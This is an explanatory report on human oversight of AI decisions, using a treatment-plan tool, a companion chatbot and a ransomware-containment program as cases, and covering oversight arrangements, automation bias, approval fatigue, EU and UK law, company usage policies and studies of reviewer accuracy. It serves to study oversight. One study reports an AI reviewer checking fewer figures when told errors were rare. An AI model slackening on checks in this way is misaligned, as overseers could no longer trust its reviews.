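# Human oversight of AI in cybersecurity, mental health care and emotional support

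## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor the system and intervene. They consider it effective if harm becomes less likely or less severe. Laws, company policies and professional rules increasingly require oversight for decisions that AI could make alone. The usual slogan is "human in the loop", but people use that phrase for very different things. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that it can mean a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

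Three invented cases illustrate the differences. In a mental health clinic, an AI system reads a new patient's notes and drafts a treatment plan with weekly therapy sessions and a date for reassessment. At two in the morning, a man whose wife died in the spring writes to a companion chatbot (one meant for an ongoing personal relationship rather than a task), and it answers within seconds. On a hospital's network, a security program detects that a server is encrypting files the way ransomware does, and disconnects it. Security staff call this containment, which means cutting off a device, account or network to stop an attack from spreading. Disconnecting the server saves the rest of the network if the program is right, but a false alarm cuts the wards off from patient records in the middle of a shift.

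### Four arrangements

With a human in the loop, the AI's output has no effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. In after-the-fact review, a person examines a sample of the AI's past actions, or the cases that people appeal. A reserved decision is one that only a person may make, however accurate the AI is. The reviewer is the person who checks the output and has the power to change or reject it.

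| | Treatment plan | Chatbot at night | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human in the loop** | The plan reaches the patient only after a clinician approves it | Each reply waits until a staff member releases it | The program proposes disconnection and waits for an analyst's approval |
| **Human on the loop** | The plan goes out by itself; a clinician sees it and can withdraw it | Replies go out at once; a staff member follows the conversation and can take over | The program disconnects the server; an analyst on duty can reconnect it |
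| **After-the-fact review** | A clinician reads a sample of last month's plans and any that drew complaints | Staff read a sample of old conversations and any that users reported | The security team goes through last week's disconnections |
| **Reserved decision** | A clinician decides on the treatment | A person answers the man | An analyst decides whether to disconnect; the program may only raise the alarm |

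One way to tell the forms of oversight apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the plan stays in a drafts folder, while with a human on the loop, the server that the AI disconnected stays disconnected. Baum and Laux call the first person a gate and the second a switch. In after-the-fact review, the conversation ended days ago, and the reviewer can only change how the chatbot answers next time. A clinic that holds its plans for a weekly batch check is not doing after-the-fact review, despite the delay, because it can still catch a bad plan before it reaches the patient.

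This test gives the same result for a human in the loop and a reserved decision, because in both cases nothing happens without the person. They differ in why the person is there. Better accuracy is a reason to relax an approval step, but not to hand a reserved decision to the system. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) widely expected to start with a human in the loop and move to a human on the loop as confidence in the system grew. The exception was a defence case, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

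Even when a decision is reserved for people, they may have little real influence on it if the AI does all the preparation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program's rating. Anyone who reserves a decision for people therefore also has to decide how much of the preparation a machine may do.

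The drawbacks of each arrangement depend on the case. A patient can usually wait a day for a clinician to read a treatment plan. For the grieving man, an approval step turns an instant answer into a wait, and the service needs staff all night. A human on the loop keeps the speed but protects him less than the name suggests, because the staff member can stop the next message but not one he has already read. The analyst can reconnect a server in moments, but the wards will already have worked for an hour without records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It advises combining arrangements according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or those involving vulnerable people.

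One product can run under several oversight arrangements at once. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on the particular decision, and the answer may differ between decisions made by the same machine.

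The idea that control comes in degrees goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles that set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. In the later wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this change as one more step, when the person's role changes in kind. An example from a clinic supports their objection. A plan that waits for approval looks almost the same on screen as one that goes out at five o'clock unless the clinician objects. But if the clinician is too busy to look, the patient gets no plan in the first case and an unchecked plan in the second.

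### Disclosure and testing

Two other safeguards are often mistaken for oversight. The first is telling people that they are dealing with AI. This helps the grieving man decide how much weight to give the answers, but it gives nobody the power to stop a harmful one. The second is a notice, which many chat services add, that the system can make mistakes and that users should check its responses. Much of the work of oversight then falls to the user, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and a man in fresh grief at two in the morning is badly placed to do it.

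Testing before release can show how often a system fails on the cases that the testers chose. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that this cannot be enough for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

Human intervention also cannot substitute for a safe, well-tested system. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use. The regulator said in an earlier paper that organisations may test too little if they assume a reviewer will catch any remaining errors.

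### What a reviewer needs

A clinician who clicks "approve" on forty plans without reading them still counts as a human in the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that a person on the loop who really watches may protect people better than such a clinician does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective oversight requires a person who has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own attention and actions, and wants to reduce the risk. In a workplace, that person needs competence, information, time, authority to refuse the AI's output, and protection from being penalized for refusing it.

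Poland's public employment service fell short on all five. According to the EDPS, between 2014 and 2019 it used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups by age, education, work history and similar data, and the group determined how much help a person got. Advisers could formally override the program, but they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, so an adviser who suspected a mistake had no standard to cite. The program also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they fitted the job seeker, and better training alone would not have solved this. Because of excessive workloads, even advisers who could have judged the fit often had no time to try. Some local managers prohibited overrides, so advisers could not act even on a correct objection. Others only discouraged overrides, for fear of scrutiny from above, but an adviser who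 made one still had to go against a manager's wishes.

The Polish case cannot show how much each gap mattered, because so much went wrong at once. Other cases in the same EDPS paper come closer to isolating a single gap. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group with expertise, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff did have the power to override a notice and understood enough to do so. However, management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. Such targets discourage careful review even without threats, because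 anyone who reads carefully falls behind.

The closest parallel to the treatment plan is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, some of which were unsafe, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. These doctors were cancer specialists, so medical competence alone was not enough to oversee the system.

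Organisations can do something about each gap. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, plain-language reasons for each decision under review, and authority to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". It also includes recording and analysing every override. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let a bad output stand if they know that overriding it means filing a report. Software that automatically logs both approvals and refusals would avoid most of this problem.

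### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A reviewer can have all of this and still approve a bad output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the clinician has read in the notes that the patient stopped a drug because of its side effects. The draft plan recommends the same drug, and the clinician approves it because the drafts are usually good. If the notes had not mentioned the side effects, the same approval would result from missing information, not automation bias. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to focus on other things. After a long period without bad consequences, that habit can turn into carelessness.

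Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention when approving many outputs, most of them correct. It builds up with repetition, whereas automation bias can occur on the first case of the day. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time with AI agents that ask permission before acting. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore be weak evidence that anyone trusts the system or has looked at what it does.

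Automation bias and approval fatigue call for different remedies. A reviewer can guard against automation bias by forming a view of the case before seeing the AI's answer. The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, which is partly why Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its programming tool Claude Code. But fewer requests also mean more actions that nobody has approved. Experiments give mixed results about how well reviewers catch a machine's errors.

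### The irony of supervision

A long-standing objection to relying on human supervisors is that they lose the skills they need to intervene. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching is out of practice. Yet taking over requires more skill than normal running, because something has already gone wrong. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

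Bainbridge also argued that supervising a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" for a person. An organisation installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, using more factors. A supervisor therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place, it is unclear why it should prevail when the supervisor and the computer disagree.

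Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony now applies to AI agents. The parallel with the plants Bainbridge described is closest for the security analyst. If the program handles all the routine attacks, the analyst sees only the unusual ones and has little recent practice with either kind. The parallel is weaker for a clinician who reads AI drafts but still treats patients every day, though it becomes stronger if the clinician stops writing treatment plans altogether. The argument about judgement also assumes that the machine has all the relevant information, but a clinician may know something that isn't in the notes, such as that a patient missed three sessions because she lost her job. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors.

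Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them practice on a simulator. The EDPS checklist similarly includes a periodic test of how operators decide without the system. Bainbridge thought no amount of practice would help with failures that unfold within seconds, which need a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

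## Which decisions do current rules say a person must check?

Lawmakers and AI companies have listed particular decisions that need human involvement, but no general law requires a person to check everything an AI system does. In Europe, the main lists come from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the UK's recent rewrite of that law. Anthropic and OpenAI also set conditions for anyone who uses their models. These rules cover the treatment plan reasonably well, but they mostly don't cover the grieving man or the hospital server.

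### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest requirements on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text of the provision on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to:

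- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use these abilities on a particular case. A benefits office could let a high-risk system issue decisions by itself while an official watches and can reverse them, so a human on the loop may be enough. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though police and border forces are among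 the most likely users.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions a reviewer's workload or protection from reprisals, which mattered a great deal in the Polish employment service, though a court might read "support" to include both. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's approach to automation bias puts too much of the burden on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes. It also questions how anyone could enforce the clause's duty to be aware of the bias. An inspector can check whether a clinician attended training, but cannot easily check whether she had automation bias in mind when she approved an output.

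Which systems are high-risk? One group consists of regulated products, or safety components of them, that need a safety assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices belong here. The other group is in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
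7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the listed uses are assessing eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of uses is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can change it.

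Under the draft guidelines, a provider also cannot take a system off the high-risk list by adding a person who approves its output, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The Durham police program only advised officers, but a similar AI system would be high-risk under the Act because Annex III covers assessments of the risk of reoffending.

A provider can also exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that converts scanned benefit forms into text might qualify. Systems that profile people can't be exempted. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission assesses the modules as one system if together they influence the decision. It treats groups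 of AI agents that work together the same way. The provider first decides whether its own system is exempt, but it has to document its reasons and register the system.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems already on the market get a further grace period.

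According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would specify how companies can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company preparing for Article 14 therefore has the list of abilities above, but no official standard for what counts as enough.

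### Data protection law

Article 22 of an older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face tighter limits.

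Article 22 applies according to the effect of a decision, so it can cover one made by a twenty-year-old spreadsheet formula as well as one made by a language model. Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". European courts have made that harder. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

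The UK put this idea into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act's provisions on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or specify what evidence a reviewer must read.

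The UK tightened the definition but now lets organisations automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for health data and other sensitive information. For an ordinary loan application, the UK has therefore moved from generally restricting automation towards requiring human review on request. This helps an applicant who notices a problem and has the energy to pursue it.

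### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

The strictest general rule on timing comes from a company, Anthropic. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations before they reach someone who might rely on them, or before anyone acts on them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the output and have authority to change it. They need training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one. They also remain responsible for the result, and the person affected must be told clearly that AI was involved. The contract therefore requires a human in the loop and includes most of the conditions for effective review.

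The requirement covers eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic describes the recommendations covered in each area. The medical entry includes diagnosing a condition, changing a dose and creating a treatment plan, and it specifically names assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition. The employment entry even includes setting shifts. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from August 2025, presented the high-risk requirements as rules for consumer-facing uses. The current list also covers decisions where the people affected never see the model's output, such as an employer's ranking of job applicants.

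Anthropic has different rules for machines that can injure people. Many of these machines would be useless if a person had to approve each movement, so Anthropic accepts a human on the loop. If a model's output moves a vehicle or an industrial press without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. A separate controller must also enforce limits on speed, force or temperature, whatever the model outputs.

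Anthropic prohibits the use of its models to make or suggest criminal justice decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release, even if a person reviews the output. This is stricter than requiring a person to make the decision, because it also limits how much of the preparation the AI may do. Anthropic says it may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. The AI Act classes many police uses as high-risk but permits them.

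OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and broader. They bar "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban applies when a step materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. Most of the twelve areas OpenAI names resemble Anthropic's, but it adds critical infrastructure, product safety components and national security. The list follows the words "such as", so other areas could count too. A separate clause forbids tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

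OpenAI does not specify who the reviewer should be, what they should look at or whether they must be able to change the output. A developer could therefore satisfy OpenAI's rule with less effort than Anthropic's. But OpenAI's rule recently became broader. The previous version of its *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions", and the current one refers to "actions", which include transactions and submissions. The new wording fits AI agents better, because an agent that files a tenant's court papers may not have decided anything about the tenant, but she could lose her home if it files the wrong ones.

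### What puts a decision on the list

The AI Act comes closest to explaining how to choose which decisions a person must check. Article 7, which governs additions to Annex III, requires the Commission to consider how severe the harm could be, how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed, whether people depend on the result or are in a weak position, and what redress the law already offers. These factors and the exclusions in the company policies suggest five criteria: severity, reversibility, effect on a particular person, need for judgement, and whether the person can contest the result.

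The rules all focus on decisions about particular people that could affect them severely. Anthropic introduces its list by referring to health, legal rights, finances, livelihoods and access to housing, education or essential services. In the European Commission's examples, a credit-scoring system is high-risk if it scores individuals but not if it scores only companies. Anthropic likewise excludes business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

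The need for judgement is a less reliable guide. Anthropic excludes cases in which the model applies a fixed rule or formula without exercising judgement about the individual. The AI Act is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. It is reasonable not to ask a clinician to check an addition, but a fixed formula can be wrong for thousands of people at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a formula that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings had varied. A similar scheme could fall outside both lists, although Article 22 would still apply to it in the EU.

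Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. Comparing two possible decisions by an AI system, to grant her the full amount or to refuse, shows how the criteria work.

Three of the rules treat granting and refusing a benefit alike. The European Commission classes systems that determine whether authorities should grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits as high-risk, and one of its examples is a system that decides on unemployment benefit. Article 22 covers both outcomes because both have legal effects. OpenAI's policy refers to steps that materially affect access to essential services, which includes both outcomes. Only Anthropic distinguishes between them, requiring a qualified person to review a refusal but, where the law permits, waiving review if the decision is wholly favourable to the claimant. The waiver also covers paying an insurance claim, approving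 coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, and granting eligibility for a healthcare programme. Review is still required if the system awards a reduced amount or attaches conditions.

Anthropic's distinction makes sense in terms of severity. A wrongful refusal could leave her unable to pay the rent, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, part of the Act's preamble, says benefit applicants typically depend on the payments and are in a vulnerable position. She can appeal, but the rent is due before the appeal ends. A wrongful grant costs the state money and does her no immediate harm. Refusals also often require more judgement than grants. If her record plainly meets the conditions, there is little to judge, whereas a refusal may depend on whether she resigned freely or left because her employer had stopped paying her.

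A wholly favourable decision can still harm her if it is later reversed. If the office discovers its mistake a year later and demands the money back, she could owe money she has already spent. Under Anthropic's policy, a person would have to review a new decision about her entitlement, but by then the harm may be hard to avoid.

Someone who is wrongly refused will probably contest the decision, but hardly anyone contests a wrongful grant. An office that automates approvals therefore needs to find wrongful grants itself, for instance by reviewing a random sample afterwards. Automation should also leave staff more time for refusals, which helps because approval fatigue sets in quickly. However, reviewers will then see only files that the AI did not approve in full. They will know its assessment before they open a file, and automation bias could lead them to accept it.

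Anthropic also leaves hiring and loan approvals out of the waiver, though both favour the successful applicant. Hiring one person usually means rejecting another, and a loan may ruin a borrower who cannot repay it. It is easiest to establish that a decision is favourable when the person gains something, owes nothing for it and has no rivals, and relatively few decisions meet all three conditions.

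### Treatment, emotional support and network defence

The table applies the rules to the three cases from the start.

| | Treatment plan | Emotional support chatbot | Disconnecting a hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Not listed as such | Not listed as such |
| **GDPR and UK law** | Restricted if no person is meaningfully involved | A reply is rarely a significant decision about the user | Not a decision about a person |
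| **Anthropic** | A qualified person must review it first | Outside the review rule unless it assesses, diagnoses or treats | Outside the review rule |
| **OpenAI** | Needs human review, and a licensed professional where the advice requires a licence | Outside the licence rule unless its advice requires a licence | Possibly needs review |

The company policies clearly require a person to check the treatment plan. Under the AI Act, the answer depends largely on what the provider intends the software to do. A program sold for diagnosing depression or recommending treatment is likely to be a medical device, but a general writing assistant that a clinician uses for the same purpose may not be. If a public authority used AI to decide whether the patient was eligible for state-funded therapy, Annex III would apply instead. Some US states go further than any of these rules and forbid AI from making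 therapeutic decisions.

Annex III does not list emotional support. A chatbot could still count as high-risk under the entry on emotion recognition, which covers systems that infer feelings from biometric data. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft guidelines include smartwatches in this group if they detect feelings while tracking data such as heart rate. A companion chatbot that analysed the tremor in a grieving man's voice might therefore be high-risk, while one that read his typed account of the funeral would not be. This is odd because the typed account probably reveals more about his state of mind.

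Anthropic's policy excludes "wellness content", such as education about sleep, stress or exercise, from its high-risk recommendations. The exclusion does not mention companionship or consolation, but those are not on the high-risk list anyway. However, a conversation can move from consolation to a medical question. A man might describe how much he misses his wife, then half an hour later mention that he has stopped eating and ask whether he should double his sleeping tablets. An answer about the dose would be a medical recommendation, and a qualified person would have to review it before he saw it. A chatbot that replies within seconds cannot wait for that review, so in practice its developer has to stop it from giving such an answer or pass the man on to a person. Before that point, the policy does not require anyone to monitor the conversation, but the service must disclose that it is AI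 and follow the policy's general bans, such as the one on encouraging self-harm.

Defensive security systems fall outside the high-risk category for a different reason. The Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that monitors an energy grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. By contrast, a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk because its direct purpose is to prevent physical harm.

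The hospital program is even further from the list, because Annex III's infrastructure entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. The European Commission's energy grid example describes a system that only raises alerts and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. It does not settle the case of a program that can disconnect part of a power station, because that program acts on the equipment itself, even though its purpose may also be purely defensive. There may also be exceptions for particular products. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that took a stricter view of AI security components in wireless devices, but that document appears to predate the 2026 amendment, which narrowed the definition of a safety component.

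OpenAI's policy is the most likely to cover disconnecting the server. Its list includes critical infrastructure and medicine, and cutting off patient records could materially affect a patient's safety. If the policy does apply, disconnecting the server without human review would breach it, even if waiting for review let the ransomware spread. OpenAI does not say whether having a person who can reconnect the server afterwards would count as human review. The stakes in most security work, such as blocking a suspicious email or isolating one laptop, are too low for the rule to apply. Both companies have separate rules on hacking itself.

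The lists are designed for cases with an applicant, a file and an outcome that someone can appeal. A conversation has no single outcome, and its harm may build up over months of individually harmless replies. A program that disconnects a server affects everyone on the ward without making a decision about any of them. Both the conversation and the disconnection would be candidates for oversight if severity were the only criterion. They are missing from the lists mainly because the other criteria, especially the effect on a particular person and the chance to contest a result, come from administrative decisions and do not fit them well.

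### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities will handle most enforcement of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. The maximum fine for breaching Article 14 is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. The rules do not apply yet, so there is no record of enforcement.

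The Commission has begun to use other parts of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, but those requests concern how the companies manage their models' risks, not whether a clinic or benefits office has a competent reviewer. The Commission is also preparing for the high-risk rules. It is consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must complete, which includes a description of their human oversight. The consultation runs until January 2027. According to Uuk, the Act's advisory forum also discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for future advice.

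Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and its UK counterpart, and individuals can also go to court, as the Uber drivers did. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher, but actual penalties have been much smaller. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several breaches, including its failure to let riders obtain human intervention and contest decisions made by its algorithms. Cases like these usually start with someone who knows that an automated decision went against them, which is another reason wrongful approvals and harmful conversations seldom reach a regulator.

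Anthropic and OpenAI enforce their own policies. Anthropic can warn, restrict or cut off a customer, and OpenAI can withdraw access, subject to appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, under an earlier version of the policy. The total does not show how many of them, if any, had skipped a required human review. The company would find it hard to detect a skipped review, because its systems can monitor the request for a treatment plan and the plan that the model returns, but the review happens afterwards, in the clinic's own software or in a clinician's head.

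## Does a human check make AI decisions safer?

A human check makes AI decisions safer if the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause. Reviewers can cause harm because they sometimes overturn an output that was right. Suppose an AI system errs at rate *e*, and a reviewer catches and fixes a share *d* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

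*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The part before the plus sign is the AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the part after it is the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Suppose a clinician who reviews AI treatment plans catches 60% of the bad ones and spoils 2% of the good ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 plans.

| AI error rate | Bad plans before review | Bad plans missed | Good plans spoiled | Bad plans after review |
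|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 204 |

Review cuts a 5% error rate to 3.9%, but it raises a 1% error rate to about 2.4%. The clinician performs equally well in every row, but with a better AI she has fewer errors to catch and more good plans that she could wrongly change. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.2% here.

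### What changes as AI improves

If *d* and *f* stay the same, the error rate after review cannot fall below 2%, even with a perfect AI. If the AI's error rate were 1%, review would help only if the clinician spoiled fewer than about one in 165 good plans.

In practice *d* and *f* probably both fall, because people who look for something rare miss it more often and raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A clinician who checks a very accurate AI may therefore drift towards approving everything, in which case the check does little harm but also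 little good. The pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises as the AI becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026).

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

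The model gives every error the same weight. In the 1% row, the clinician fixes 60 bad plans and spoils 198 good ones, so review is still worthwhile if a typical bad plan does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a typical spoiled one. Putting a patient back on a drug that made her ill could easily be that much worse than needlessly changing her sessions from weekly to fortnightly.

The model also assumes that the clinician reads every plan. Suppose instead that software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 plans as doubtful, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. The clinician reads only those, fixes 48 bad plans and spoils about 18 good ones, which lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.7% with a tenth of the reading. This depends on how well the software detects bad plans. If it picked the 1,000 plans at random, she would fix about 6 and spoil about 20.

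Finally, checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up ten hours. Checking every draft then saves time only if more than 4.5% of them contain an error. In the same paper, researchers tested an AI reviewer on drafts of which 30% contained a planted error. The reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when they told it the rate was 3% than when they told it the truth. The reviewer was a language model, so the result is weak evidence about people, but a human reviewer who believes errors are rare has the same reason to check less.

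### How well people and AI work together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 100 experiments comparing people, AI and the two combined. Most used older kinds of AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

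Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

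These averages don't settle whether oversight works. In many of the experiments, people used an AI to help with their own work rather than approving its decisions. Comparing the pair with the better of the two working alone is also a demanding test, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. Still, the results are evidence against the common assumption that a person and an AI will make up for each other's weaknesses.

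### What professionals do with wrong advice

To measure automation bias directly, researchers deliberately give people wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

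Later trials with language models found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. The scores average over all six cases, so the drop on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

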